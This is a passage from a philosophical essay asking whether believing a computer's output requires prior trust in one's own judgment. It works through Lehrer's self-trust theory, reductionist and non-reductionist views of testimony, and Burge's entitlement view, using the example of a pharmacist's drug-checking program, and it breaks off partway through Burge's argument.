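# Does Trusting a Computer's Output Require Trusting Yourself First?

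## What it means to take a computer's word

Since the eighteenth century, epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified (roughly, reasonable) belief, have argued about when someone may believe a thing merely because another person said it. Computers raise a version of the same problem. Anyone who believes a weather app or a chatbot seems to be relying on their own judgment that the machine is reliable, and some philosophers have concluded that trust in a machine depends on prior trust in oneself. Others hold that people can accept a machine's output without having any opinion about their own judgment. Much of this disagreement arises because writers use the words "prior" and "trust" to mean different things.

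Suppose a patient who is already on one medicine brings a pharmacist a prescription for another. The pharmacist uses a program to check whether the patient may take the two together. The program's output is yes, and she hands over the new medicine.

She relied on more than the program. She needed her eyesight to read the screen, and she needed to understand the answer so that she wouldn't confuse "these two are safe together" with "no entry found for one of these names". She drew on her memory of the program's record, perhaps including the time it flagged a combination she had missed. She also judged that the program is reliable on this question. That took more than remembering its record, because a program that does well on common pairs of drugs may do badly on a drug that came to market last spring.

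She could have a second program check the first, but then someone has to read the second program's output. The philosopher William Alston made this point in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) with the example of a goldfinch outside a kitchen window. To check someone's report of the bird without looking for himself, he could set up a camera, have another instrument read the photographs, and have a third record what the second one read. A person must still use their senses to find out what the last instrument shows. Alston wanted to show how hard it is to test the senses without using them, but his point applies to any chain of devices whose final output a person has to read.

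### The terms

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean a claim that a speaker offers for others to believe on the speaker's word, so a colleague who mentions that the clinic shuts at six is testifying. C. A. J. Coady's stricter definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out, requires the statement to be evidence for what it states, the speaker to be competent on the matter, and the audience to need evidence on some open question. Critics reply that a known crank who insists that people often burst into flames has still testified, even though the statement is worthless as evidence. Jennifer Lackey splits the notion in two, so that something can count as testimony either because the speaker means to convey information or because a hearer reasonably takes it that way.

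An instrument, such as a thermometer, gives readings that carry information, but it doesn't assert anything. Duede notes that scientists often use deep-learning models (programs that pick up patterns from large amounts of data) much as they use thermometers. The pharmacist's program produces sentences, as a speaker does, though philosophers dispute whether a computer can testify at all.

The pharmacist may believe the answer "yes" simply because she reads it. She accepts it only when she takes it as true after weighing it, with the aim of holding truths and avoiding errors. This sense of "accept" comes from Keith Lehrer, the American philosopher who argued that trust in an instrument rests on trust in oneself.

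To rely on a source is to think or act in a way that turns out well only if the source is right. Most philosophers who write about trust think it involves more than reliance. Katherine Dormandy, in her *Introduction* (2020) to a volume on trust and knowledge, explains the difference with an old story about Immanuel Kant, whose daily walk was so punctual that the neighbours could set their clocks by it. They relied on him but did not trust him in the full sense, because he owed them nothing and they would have had no cause to feel betrayed if he had overslept. Dormandy allows that people also speak of trusting shelves and software, and the pharmacist trusts her program in this looser sense. If the answer is wrong, she may feel let down by the company that sold the program, but it would be odd for her to resent the program itself.

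Self-trust is trust in one's own faculties and judgment as guides to truth. Here too, "trust" may suggest more than is meant. Dormandy points out that the best-known defenders of self-trust mostly describe reliance on one's faculties; Linda Zagzebski even compares it to trusting her car. Dormandy thinks this leaves out that a person also decides when to use which faculty and how carefully, and can hold herself to a standard in doing so. The pharmacist relies on her eyes, but she also counts on herself to have read to the end of the line. Most of the arguments about computers require only self-trust in the sense of reliance.

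A defeater, the last term, is information that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. Some defeaters concern the claim, such as a medical journal's report of harm from this combination. Others concern the source, such as a notice that the program's data are two years out of date. A defeater can itself be defeated. If the pharmacist learns that the notice was about a different version of the program, her original justification is restored, and her belief has no undefeated defeater.

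### The dispute over human testimony

Philosophers disagreed about trusting other people's word long before anyone asked about trusting computers, and both sides of that disagreement reappear in the later debate. David Hume held that confidence in what others report comes only from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony". We have checked reports, found them mostly true, and infer that the next one is probably true. Thomas Reid answered, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, that if belief in others came from experience, it would be weakest in small children and strengthen with age. In fact, the reverse is true. Reid concluded that people are naturally inclined to believe what others tell them and later learn restraint from experience.

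Reductionists, who follow Hume, hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable and has no undefeated defeater, meaning a reason for doubt that has not itself been answered. The positive reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, who follow Reid, drop the requirement for positive reasons. They hold that a hearer is entitled by default to believe what people say, unless a defeater turns up.

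The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. If someone asks the pharmacist why she thinks the program is reliable, she might say that the hospital approved it, that its makers published a validation study, and that its answers agree with the standard handbook. All of these reasons rest on somebody else's word. Without them, she has only what she has seen herself, perhaps some patients who took an approved combination and were fine afterwards. This is weak evidence if the dangerous combinations harm only a few of the people who take them. James Van Cleve, who defends reductionism, replies to this kind of worry that he has personally confirmed thousands of reports, such as that there is beer in the fridge. He thinks what matters is the share of his checks that came out right, even if he has checked few of his beliefs. This is a fair answer for everyday reports, but it helps the pharmacist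 much less, because she cannot check a drug interaction just by looking, and a good record on household matters is little evidence of reliability in pharmacology. Elizabeth Fricker, also a reductionist, similarly objected to treating testimony as a single category, because people are far more reliable on some subjects than on others. Local reductionists such as Fricker therefore ask for reasons to believe this speaker on this occasion, rather than reasons to believe testimony in general.

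Non-reductionists face the opposite problem, gullibility. Their rule seems to let a reader believe an anonymous blogger as long as the reader has no reason to doubt the post (a "defeater"). In Lackey's example, passing aliens drop a notebook in which they seem to have written, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no defeater, but also no reason to think the marks mean what they seem to mean. Some non-reductionists respond by requiring hearers to watch for defeaters as well as lack them. This brings them close to Fricker's view, though hearers still don't need positive reasons to trust the speaker before believing.

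### Three readings of one claim

The claim that trusting a computer requires trusting oneself first concerns what a hearer must think of herself, whereas reductionists and non-reductionists argue about what she must think of the speaker. People who make the claim can have very different requirements in mind.

On the weak reading, accepting an output requires only that one use one's own faculties. It is hard to deny that the pharmacist has to see the answer, understand it and make up her mind. Robert Audi makes the parallel point about people when he calls testimony "operationally dependent" on perception, since nobody can take a speaker's word without hearing or reading it. Tyler Burge replies that a mathematician must also see the marks on the page to follow a proof, yet seeing them is no part of what justifies the theorem. Whether or not Burge is right about testimony, the weak reading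 requires no opinion of oneself, so any pharmacist who reads the screen and decides satisfies it. The requirement goes unmet only when no human is involved, as with a dispensing cabinet that unlocks whenever the program returns yes, and in that case nobody has accepted the output.

The middle reading adds that one must have no undefeated reason to doubt one's own judgment of the source. Say the pharmacist learns that over the past year she recommended every program her hospital tried out, including two that it later withdrew for dangerous errors. The program in front of her may still be excellent, but her believing so is now poor evidence that it is. On the middle reading, she may not accept the program's yes on the strength of her own assessment until she has an answer to that doubt. Before she learned of her record, she met this condition without needing to think about how well she judges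 software.

On the strong reading, the pharmacist must have a justified belief that she is trustworthy in judging the source. She needs something to support that belief, such as a record comparing her past verdicts on programs with how those programs turned out. Hardly any pharmacist can have kept such a record. Silva defends a similar view of perception in *How To Be Conservative*, on which perceptual experience justifies a belief only if the perceiver also has justification to believe that such experiences are reliable. One standard objection is that this over-intellectualizes ordinary seeing. The objection applies more strongly to the strong reading, which requires the belief itself, whereas a person can have justification to believe something she has never considered.

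Anyone who meets the strong demand also meets the middle one, because someone who justifiably believes that she judges programs well has no undefeated reason to think otherwise. Everyone who accepts an output meets the weak demand. But meeting a weaker demand does not guarantee meeting a stronger one, so a proof that everybody must use their own eyes does not support the strong reading.

### Two senses of "prior"

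One thing can come before another in time, as when the pharmacist trained before she used the program and put on her glasses before she read the screen. One belief can also come before another in justification, meaning the second is justified only if there is independent justification for the first.

Crispin Wright's example of the twins Jessica and Jocelyn, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013), shows how this second kind of priority works. Nobody can tell the twins apart. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica and conclude that she is Jessica, and therefore not Jocelyn. But her looks support the first conclusion only if you have a separate reason to rule Jocelyn out, so you cannot use her looks to rule Jocelyn out. When you got that reason doesn't matter. Someone could whisper that Jocelyn is abroad just as the girl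 walks in.

Wright extends the thought to inquiry in general. Every inquiry has presuppositions, conditions such that anyone who doubted them at the outset would have to doubt the worth of the inquiry. He includes the proper working of the inquirer's faculties and the reliability of the instruments, and the pharmacist's inquiry presupposes both. Conservatives, including Wright, hold that she needs independent justification for such presuppositions before the result can justify anything. Liberals such as James Pryor, who developed the view for perception, require only that she have no reason to doubt them. The conservative position resembles the strong reading, and the liberal position resembles the middle one. But Wright softens his position. He thinks people have an entitlement to accept the most basic presuppositions, meaning a right to believe them without needing an argument for the source's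 reliability. If the pharmacist could believe in her own good judgment on those terms, the strong reading would require very little more of her than the middle one. It would require much more only if the justification had to consist of evidence.

The strong reading looks sillier than it is if we confuse the two senses of "prior". Wilfrid Sellars (1956), in *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, faced this problem with the simplest kind of observation. He rejected what he called the "thermometer view", on which a person who reliably says "this is green" in front of green things thereby knows that they are green. A thermometer responds to temperature in the same reliable way. Sellars argued that, to have knowledge, the speaker must also recognize the authority of her report, and so must know that her reports of this kind are reliable signs of green things. This seems to lead to a regress,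 because she could learn that only from earlier observations, each of which would have required the same knowledge beforehand. Sellars replied that she needs the knowledge only now. She can cite past occasions she remembers, when she said "green" and the thing was green, even if she did not count as knowing those facts at the time.

A defender of the strong reading can say the same about the pharmacist. The claim is that her justification for believing the program's "yes" depends, today, on justification for thinking that she judges such programs well. She need not have certified her own judgment before she first used a computer. Children who learned from screens before they could assess themselves refute the claim that self-assessment must come first. They are also awkward for the claim about justification, but its defender can reply that the children's early beliefs were useful but not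 justified. Van Cleve says this about children who believe their parents.

### How a proof of one reading passes for a proof of another

It is easy to slide from the weak claim to the strong one by reasoning that the pharmacist uses her judgment in accepting the answer, that her acceptance would be unjustified if her judgment were bad, and that she must therefore have reason to think her judgment is good.

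The first two steps are plausible, but the third does not follow from them. They show at most that her judgment must be good, which is a condition on how her mind works, regardless of what she thinks about it. That would be enough for reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields truths. Alston, in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, found the same mistake in a passage by Lehrer about colour. Lehrer had argued that a person to whom something looks red cannot justifiably conclude that it is red without information that the conditions, and his own state, are normal. Alston agreed that they have to be normal, but asked why the person must also have the information: "Why is it not enough that it be so?"

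He thought Lehrer had confused two beliefs on different levels, the belief that the thing is red and the belief that the first belief is justified. Establishing the second does require evidence about conditions and observers. The same distinction applies to the pharmacist. If an inspector asks how she knows that her judgment of the program is any good, she needs evidence about herself to answer. It does not follow that she needed that evidence at the counter, when the only question was whether the patient could take both medicines.

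Removing this bad argument for the strong reading does not show that the reading is false, and there are better arguments for it. Sellars gave a reason for his demand that authority be recognized. Another argument comes from Laurence BonJour and starts from the middle reading. He describes a man with a reliable but untested power of clairvoyance, which one day produces a belief in him. If the man had strong evidence that the power was unreliable, the belief would clearly lack justification. BonJour thinks it lacks justification just as clearly when the man has no evidence about the power at all. He therefore calls it an "untenable half-way house" to ban contrary evidence without demanding favourable evidence. If the same reasoning applies to the pharmacist's judgment of programs, anyone who accepts the middle reading seems to have to accept the strong one.

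Some philosophers do not share the intuition. Christopher Green, in a reply reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that courts apply the middle reading to fraud without difficulty. A victim who merely lacked positive evidence of the seller's honesty can claim justified reliance, but one who ignored warning signs cannot. This shows that the reading is workable, though courts have reasons to protect fraud victims that have nothing to do with the nature of justification. The example has a more serious weakness. Almost everyone has good reason to think that clairvoyance does not exist, so a man who finds himself with clairvoyant beliefs probably already has a defeater, and his beliefs can be ruled unjustified on the middle reading, without the strong one. A pharmacist assessing a drug program within her own field has no such general reason for doubt, though she may be much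 closer to the clairvoyant's position in her first week with an unfamiliar kind of program.

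## The argument that trust in an instrument rests on trust in oneself

Keith Lehrer developed the fullest argument for the strong reading, and it is easiest to understand through a puzzle he raised about instruments. Two people read the same gauge, which is working properly, and both come to believe the true information it gives. Only one of them understands gauges of this kind. Lehrer thinks that both have received correct information, but that only the one who understands the gauge knows that the information is correct. The gauge is equally accurate for both, so the difference must be in the readers.

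Lehrer (1990), in *Theory of Knowledge*, supports this with the example of a clock that stopped at noon some months ago. Somebody who happens to look at it at exactly noon correctly believes that it is noon, but hardly anyone would say they know it. Lehrer then supposes that the clock is running properly but the person has no idea whether it is. He says they still don't know it is noon. They have the information from a reliable source, but they can't recognize it as correct.

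The verdict on the running clock is much easier to resist. A reliabilist may well say that someone who reads a running clock knows the time, because they would have been right at any other time of day too, whereas someone who reads a stopped clock at noon is right by luck. Lehrer calls this disagreement verbal and does not argue with people who want to call the first case knowledge. He is interested in a more demanding kind of knowledge, which science and law depend on and which requires the ability to tell correct information from incorrect. In his view, small children, animals and telephones that store numbers all lack this kind of knowledge.

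Given this concession, the puzzle may show what people need to recognize information as correct, but it doesn't show that they need the same thing to believe it reasonably.

Lehrer was writing about gauges, meters and clocks, but his view can be applied to the pharmacist's program. Suppose a trainee reads the same "yes" on the screen, with no idea whether the program is a tested product or an unfinished student project. The trainee and the pharmacist both have the correct answer, but on Lehrer's view only the pharmacist can know that it is correct. The trainee is too much like the telephone. The pharmacist doesn't need to understand the program's code, because Lehrer's complaint is about people who have no idea whether an instrument is working, and someone can have an idea about that without understanding the mechanism.

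### Answering every objection

According to Lehrer, the pharmacist has a particular kind of justification that the trainee lacks. He starts from a person's acceptance system, which is everything the person accepts in Lehrer's truth-seeking sense of the word. Some beliefs don't belong to it. Engel (2012), in *Trust and the doxastic family*, repeats Lehrer's example of a racist juror who believes that a black defendant is guilty but accepts that he is innocent. Mattey (2002), in *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 6*, explains that the acceptance system is the core of a larger "evaluation system", which also contains the person's preferences for accepting some things over others and the reasoning that led them from some acceptances to further ones.

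Only the evaluation system can justify an acceptance. Seeing "yes" on the screen gives the pharmacist something to consider, but she still has to decide whether the word is really there and whether it answers her question, and she can do so only by drawing on other things she accepts. As Lehrer puts it, "there is no exit from the circle of what one accepts". He is therefore a coherentist, who thinks that beliefs justify one another by mutual support, whereas foundationalists think that all justification goes back to basic beliefs that need no support. For Lehrer, this mutual support need not involve conscious reasoning. In a passage that Howard-Snyder (2004) examines, he grants that when he sees a red object he doesn't infer that it is red from anything else. He insists only that the justification for his belief depends on other information.

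To be justified, an acceptance has to survive every objection. Write r(p) for how reasonable it is for the pharmacist to accept p, given her evaluation system, and r(p | q) for how reasonable it is for her to accept p once she has accepted q. A piece of information o is an objection to p if

r(p | o) < r(p | not-o),

that is, if accepting o would leave p less reasonable for her than rejecting o would. She answers the objection if

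r(p) > r(o),

that is, if it is more reasonable for her to accept p than to accept the objection.

This rule is lenient because she doesn't have to refute the objection. Lehrer borrows an example from Fred Dretske about a visitor to a zoo who sees a zebra. It could be a mule painted with stripes, and the visitor hasn't examined the stripes. But he has no reason to think that Edinburgh Zoo would paint a mule, and Lehrer adds that the Scots are known for their honesty. The visitor satisfies the rule because it is more reasonable for him to accept that he sees a zebra than that he sees a painted mule.

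The rule is also demanding because it covers objections the pharmacist has never thought of. Her evaluation system must contain the materials to answer each one, though she need not have put the answer together.

### The justification game at the pharmacy counter

Lehrer pictures justification as a game in which a claimant asserts something and a critic raises objections one at a time. The claimant must answer every objection from her own evaluation system, and if she fails once, she is not justified. The game need not actually be played, since it only illustrates what her system would enable her to say. The pharmacist, for example, might claim on the basis of the program's output that the patient can safely take the two medicines together.

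The critic suggests to her that the program has confused one of the medicines with another that has a similar name. She remembers that the screen showed both names in full and that she checked them against the prescription, so it is more reasonable for her to accept her own claim than the critic's suggestion.

Then the critic says that programs like this one sometimes make mistakes. She can't answer that, because it is obviously true and more reasonable to accept than her claim about the medicines. Lehrer lets her "neutralize" it instead by adding a statement n, that the program is not making a mistake this time. She succeeds if r(o and n) is no less than r(o).

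This may look like cheating. A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, and is usually less probable. Suppose the objection that such programs sometimes make mistakes is 99 percent probable, and that, if it is true, there is one chance in a thousand that this program has made a mistake here. Then the conjunction is about 98.9 percent probable, slightly less than the objection alone. Lehrer replies that being reasonable to accept is not the same as being probable. The conjunction contains more information about the world, which can make up for a small added risk of error. But he declines to define reasonableness, and he lets explanatory power, simplicity and even practical value contribute to it. So she cannot calculate who has won a close round, and a round about a medicine that came to market last spring might be very close.

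The critic could also point out that the pharmacist has not tested this combination herself. Mattey's students noticed that objections of this kind make trouble for Lehrer. They imagined a farmer, indoors, who accepts that his sheep are in the field because an extremely reliable shepherd is looking after them and they have been there at this hour every day for thirty years. The farmer can't answer the apparent objection "You are not in the field", since he is surer that he is indoors than he is about the sheep. Mattey suggests that it isn't really an objection if going to look would hardly make the farmer's claim more reasonable. That may work for the farmer, but it is less convincing for the pharmacist, because a well-run test of the two medicines would tell her a great deal. She would do better to neutralize the point by adding that other people have run such tests and that the program's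 makers used the results, though she then depends on her judgment about whose word to take.

The critic may object, "You cannot tell a good program from a bad one." This counts as an objection even though the pharmacist's claim could still be true, since a hopeless judge of programs may have a good one by luck. Mattey considers the same objection to a farmer who says that he sees a sheep. The farmer can reply that he grew up around sheep and has identified thousands of them correctly. The pharmacist will have less evidence to offer, but perhaps she has used the program for six years, has compared it with the standard handbook, and noticed within a day that an earlier program was giving absurd doses for children. If her evaluation system contains enough evidence of this kind, she wins the round. She loses if she knows that she recommended every program her hospital tried out, including the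 two it later withdrew.

A pharmacist who is new to the job may have nothing in her evaluation system that bears on how well she judges software. Lehrer's rule compares the objection with her claim about the medicines, for which she may have other grounds. If she knows that most pairs of medicines are harmless together, the claim could, oddly, be more reasonable than the objection even though she has nothing to support her own judgment. But then she is hardly relying on the program, and she would have been nearly as reasonable without it. When nearly all the support for her claim comes from the program, the objection is much harder to beat, and it seems that a new pharmacist cannot beat it.

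A good overall record for the program is not always enough either. Lehrer requires the claimant to beat every competitor because of a paradox about lotteries. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, it is highly reasonable to accept that any given ticket will lose. But anyone who accepted this of every ticket would be committed to saying that no ticket wins. Lehrer avoids the paradox by noting that if ticket 1 loses, ticket 2 is slightly more likely to win. "Ticket 1 loses" is therefore an objection to "ticket 2 loses", and since the two are equally reasonable, the objection stands. Now suppose the pharmacist knows that exactly one of the program's last thousand answers was wrong, but not which one. By the same reasoning, she is not justified in accepting any of them, although each is 99.9 percent likely to be right. Real programs don't make a fixed number of errors, and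 if each answer has its own independent chance of being wrong, the paradox doesn't arise in this form. But the example shows that a high figure for reliability is not enough for Lehrer, who also wants the pharmacist to have something to say about the particular answer.

### Being right about oneself

A claimant who wins the game has what Lehrer calls personal justification, which people can have while being badly mistaken. Lehrer (1988), in *Metaknowledge*, defines knowledge more strictly, as justification that survives the correction of every error in what the person accepts. Mattey (2002), in *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*, describes a harder version of the game that tests for this, in which the critic knows everything and can order the claimant to drop any acceptance, preference or piece of reasoning that is in error.

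Someone who looks at the stopped clock at noon and assumes, as most of us would, that it is running may well win the ordinary game. In the harder game, the critic tells them to drop that assumption, and they have no reply left. Similarly, a pharmacist who wrongly thinks she is a good judge of programs has to drop that thought, and then she can't answer the objection that she cannot tell a good program from a bad one. So for Lehrer, she must both accept that she is trustworthy and be right about it.

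She can't find out by playing, since no all-knowing critic is available. Lee (2021), in *Knowledge as Objectively Justified Belief*, objects that she can hardly bridge the gap between personal justification and truth from her own point of view. Lehrer largely concedes this. To judge today whether her justification would survive correction, she can only consult what she now accepts, though she may discover next year that her justification would not have survived.

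### From self-trust to each acceptance

One objection applies to any claim at all: "You are not trustworthy in what you accept." Whatever the pharmacist might say in reply is something she accepts, so the objection threatens all of her replies together. Lehrer thinks that she must accept, against it, a principle he calls T: I am trustworthy in what I accept with the aim of truth. He then uses T to argue that each of her acceptances is reasonable. For the two medicines, the argument goes like this:

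1. I am trustworthy in what I accept with the aim of truth.
2. I accept, with that aim, that these medicines are safe together.
3. So I am trustworthy in accepting that they are safe together.
4. If I am trustworthy in accepting this, it is reasonable for me to accept it.
5. So it is reasonable for me to accept it.

The conclusion is only that her acceptance is reasonable. To be justified, she still has to answer the objections, and the argument is meant to give what she accepts enough standing for her to use it in answering them.

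Lehrer (1997), in the book *Self-Trust*, grounds reason, knowledge and wisdom in self-trust. According to Engel, the argument there starts without T and moves directly from "I accept that p with the aim of truth" to "I am trustworthy in accepting that p". Engel asks how the second is supposed to follow from the first, which is a fair question because people who aim at the truth often miss it. If T is a premise, as in the five steps above, the question becomes why anyone should grant T.

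That depends on what "trustworthy" means. Lehrer denies that a trustworthy person is simply someone who is mostly right, because a person can proceed impeccably and still be deceived through no fault of their own. Lehrer and Cohen, in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, similarly argue that reliabilists assume too strong a connection between justification and truth. Lehrer treats trustworthiness as a capacity that includes how someone corrects what they accept after a mistake, and how they improve their methods of correction. Mattey thinks this creates a difficulty for step 4. If being trustworthy means pursuing the truth with integrity, step 4 amounts to little more than the claim that someone who has reasoned as well as she can is reasonable. Mattey would prefer to understand trustworthiness as a disposition to get things right, one that may fail in unlucky circumstances. That gives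 step 4 some content, but it also makes step 1 a substantial claim about the pharmacist, and we normally support a claim about someone's disposition by looking at how they have done in the past.

There is also a gap between steps 1 and 3, because people who generally get things right can have blind spots. Suppose the pharmacist accepts a thousand things in a month and 950 of them are true. Ten of the thousand are verdicts on software, good or bad, and five of those are wrong. She is right 95 percent of the time overall, but only half the time about software. If T describes how she does in general, it helps her very little in answering a critic who doubts her judgment of programs. If T covers every subject on which she accepts anything, step 3 does follow, but then hardly anyone has good reason to accept T.

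Lehrer applies the same principle, T, to testimony. In a review of Lackey and Sosa's *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Faulkner (2007) describes the view in Lehrer's (2006) *Testimony and trustworthiness* that hearers are justified in believing speakers by their own beliefs about how trustworthy the speakers are. This is a reductionist position, so hearers need reasons that don't rest on more testimony. Lehrer agrees that observation can't supply enough of them, so he adds T. If I am trustworthy in what I accept, that includes what I accept about who else is trustworthy. As Faulkner points out, T can't rest on personal observation either, so Lehrer no longer grounds testimony in what the hearer has observed. Faulkner still classes the theory as reductionist, provided the truth of T can be understood in reliabilist terms.

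T makes it reasonable for the pharmacist to accept that the hospital's approval process is sound, even though she has never seen it at work. But T also makes it reasonable for a colleague to accept that the process is a sham. Both accept T, both are sincere, and either can go through the five steps. Lehrer can reply that reasonableness is only the beginning, and that at least one of them will lose a round when the critic gets down to details. I think that reply is right, but it means that only the details distinguish the good judge from the bad one.

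### Applying the principle to itself

The pharmacist also accepts T, so she can apply the same argument to it. She is trustworthy in what she accepts, and she accepts that she is trustworthy. She is therefore trustworthy in accepting that, and it is reasonable for her to do so. Lehrer welcomes this result and borrows a comparison from Thomas Reid, that light illuminates itself as well as other things. He also calls such loops "keystones", after the stone at the top of an arch, which holds the other stones in place and is supported by them. He doesn't claim that this argument fully justifies T, since the pharmacist also needs to know something about when she tends to make mistakes.

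The argument is circular. A person with very poor judgment who accepts T can follow the same steps to the same flattering conclusion, so reaching it is not evidence of good judgment.

Lehrer admits that this reasoning is circular, and says that anyone who offered T as a reply to a sceptic would be breaking the rules of rhetoric. He thinks T serves instead to explain why it is reasonable for the pharmacist to accept the other things she accepts. If T didn't also explain why it is reasonable to accept T itself, she would have to leave that unexplained or find a further principle, which would also need explaining. He argues that a loop is better because it leaves as little as possible unexplained.

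Mattey (2002), in *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 9*, replies that when we explain why something is so, we take for granted that it is so. Nobody would try to explain why an office has thirty people in it if it has only one. An explanation of why it is reasonable to accept T therefore assumes that it is reasonable, which is what the sceptic wanted a reason to believe. Lehrer also cannot say that we should justify as much as possible, just as we should explain as much as possible, because that aim would lead us to accept more errors along with more truths. Mattey also doubts that T explains itself. Salt dissolves in water because it is soluble, but the molecular structure of salt and water explains why it is soluble. Similarly, if the pharmacist is disposed to get things right, her training and the way her mind handles information presumably explain why.

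Mattey's objection succeeds against T as a reply to the sceptic, and Lehrer more or less agrees. Lehrer can still say that the pharmacist answers the objection in his technical sense, since relative to everything she accepts, her claim about the medicines is more reasonable than the suggestion that she is untrustworthy. Answering it in this sense doesn't require convincing the critic, but the dreadful judge can do it too. The two differ in whether they really are trustworthy, so Lehrer's final answer to scepticism is the conditional claim that if we are not deceived, we know that we are not. He acknowledges that this is close to scepticism.

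The pharmacist's critic usually has a narrower doubt, though, such as whether she can tell a good drug program from a bad one. She can check this against her record with earlier programs, if she has kept one. She will need her eyesight and memory to do so, but nobody has questioned those. This kind of mutual support is more useful because a bad record would undermine it. Circularity becomes a serious problem only when the critic doubts her judgment about everything at once, and that doubt is not specific to computers.

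### How much the argument establishes

Lehrer's theory supports the middle reading. If the pharmacist has an undefeated reason to doubt her judgment of the program, she faces an objection that she can neither answer nor neutralize, and she is not justified. One of Lehrer's examples fits this pattern. A quiz-show contestant remembers that Elizabeth died in 1603, but Lehrer says he doesn't know it, because he thinks so little of his competence in history. The example leaves open whether a contestant with no opinion of his competence either way would know the date.

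Lehrer intends the strong reading. He writes that a trustworthy source is not sufficient for knowledge "when one has no idea that this is so", and he holds that each of us must accept that we are worthy of our own trust. Mattey finds it unclear why we must. To answer the objection that she is untrustworthy, the pharmacist needs an evaluation system that makes the objection less reasonable than her claim. A system that includes many remembered successes might do that even if she had never drawn from them the conclusion that the strong reading requires, that she is trustworthy.

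Engel puts the difficulty as a dilemma. If trusting oneself is a practical choice, it can't make one's acceptances reasonable unless reasons for belief are ultimately practical. If it is a judgment that aims at truth, it has to rest on a belief that one is reliable, and Engel argues that such a belief cannot justify itself. A defender of the strong reading therefore cannot rely on T alone to support the pharmacist's belief in her own reliability, and has to say what else supports it.

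The middle and strong readings differ on the new pharmacist, who has no record of judging programs, good or bad. On the middle reading, she may accept the program's yes. On Lehrer's rules, it depends on whether she can use T when the critic says that she can't tell a good program from a bad one. If she can, she wins, but so would almost any sincere adult, and the strong reading then requires little more than the middle reading and a good opinion of oneself. If she can't, she has to wait until she has built up a record. Lehrer would then need to explain why having no evidence about one's own competence should count against an acceptance, since defenders of the middle reading deny that it does. The puzzle about the gauge doesn't help him, because the person who failed to understand the gauge lacked information about it that they could have got from the manual. They would have had to use their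 own judgment in deciding to believe the manual, but the weak reading already implies that.

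## The argument that no prior self-assessment is needed

Under Lehrer's rules, a pharmacist in her first week with drug-checking software may have to wait before she believes its "yes", because she has no record of judging such programs. Many epistemologists would let her believe it straight away. They think she need not ask how well she judges software until something gives her a reason to.

Non-reductionists argue that no prior self-assessment is needed because we have a default right to believe what others say, much like the right to believe our own eyes. Reliabilists reach the same conclusion because they ask only whether the process behind a belief is reliable, whatever the believer thinks of that process or of herself. Both can point out that small children learn from other people, which is a difficulty for the strong reading.

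### What children know

A three-year-old whose father tells her that the oven is hot knows that it is hot. She has no opinion about whether she is a good judge of her father's reliability, and she probably lacks the concepts to form one. If she needed a justified belief in her own trustworthiness, she would not know that the oven is hot, or almost anything else her parents have told her. Adults would lack much of their knowledge too, since so much of it builds on what they learned at that age.

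Tyler Burge would call the strong reading hyper-intellectualization, which means requiring ordinary believers to have thoughts that only a theorist needs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes his resistance to this as a theme throughout his career. Burge holds, for example, that children are entitled to believe what they see even though they have no concept of a perceptual state. It would be odd if they needed a more sophisticated view of themselves to believe what they are told.

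Lehrer concedes most of the point when he answers that children have information without the demanding kind of knowledge. Elizabeth Fricker answers differently in *Against Gullibility* (1994). She describes a "simple truster", who believes any serious assertion she understands and cannot conceive that it might be false. Fricker thinks small children may go through such a stage, and that everybody who speaks a language was once a simple truster. But she favours an account of knowledge on which a knower must be able to defend her belief. A simple truster cannot do that, and is not in a position to say even "Someone told me so" with full understanding.

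In a note, Fricker asks whether this is unkind to children. She replies that they learn to lie remarkably early, so they may understand quite early that speakers can say false things. She adds that people who still find her theory too demanding may really be objecting to the idea that knowledge requires justification.

The point about lying does little to support the strong reading. A four-year-old who has discovered lying has learned something about speakers, but she still has no view of how well she judges them. Fricker's other remark seems right about where the disagreement lies, and someone who is sure that the child knows about the oven can accept that remark and give up the requirement.

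A defender of the strong reading could instead say that it applies only to people capable of meeting it. On this view, the pharmacist must have an answer to the question of how well she judges programs because she is able to ask it. But being able to ask a question does not show that her other beliefs are unjustified until she answers it. Growing up does make a difference, because an adult can have evidence that her judgment is poor and, as the middle reading holds, she must not ignore it.

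### Reid, Burge and the right to believe

Reid thought that people are naturally inclined to believe what they hear, which he called the principle of credulity, and that a matching disposition to speak the truth goes with it. Credulity works well when speakers mostly say what they think. A drug program has no natural disposition to speak the truth, so anyone who extends Reid's view to software needs some other reason to expect true answers from it.

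Reid's principle also describes what people do, and a critic can ask whether they are right to do it. Christensen and Kornblith's *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (1997) places Reid first in a line of philosophers who answer that reliance on testimony is a basic presumption. Burge gave the most ambitious defence of this answer in "Content Preservation" (1993).

Under Burge's Acceptance Principle, you may accept what a speaker presents as true if you understand it and have no stronger reasons not to accept it. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) illustrates this with a stranger who says she grew up in Spokane. You have no evidence about whether she is trustworthy, but according to Burge, you are entitled to believe her.

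A person can have an entitlement, in Burge's sense, without being able to state it or even understand it. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, breaks the hearer's entitlement into two parts. She may accept that the speaker asserted what he seems to have asserted, and she may believe what he asserted. Neither step requires a "meta-justification", an argument that the ability she is using is reliable. So a pharmacist whose colleague says that the clinic shuts at six may believe it without showing that she understands English well or that colleagues usually tell the truth.

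On Burge's view, a hearer needs no belief about how reliable she is, but the ability behind her belief must in fact be working properly and be reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which people acquired it. Graham compares this to judging a heart by how it works in a body, not on a shelf. A hearer can therefore be entitled to believe a liar, even after unknowingly moving to a town full of liars, because her ability to learn from speakers would still be reliable in normal conditions.

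Why should understanding a sentence give anyone a right to believe it? Burge's argument has three steps:

1. An intelligible message presumably comes from a rational source, because only a being with beliefs and intentions, who uses reasons, can put a claim into words.
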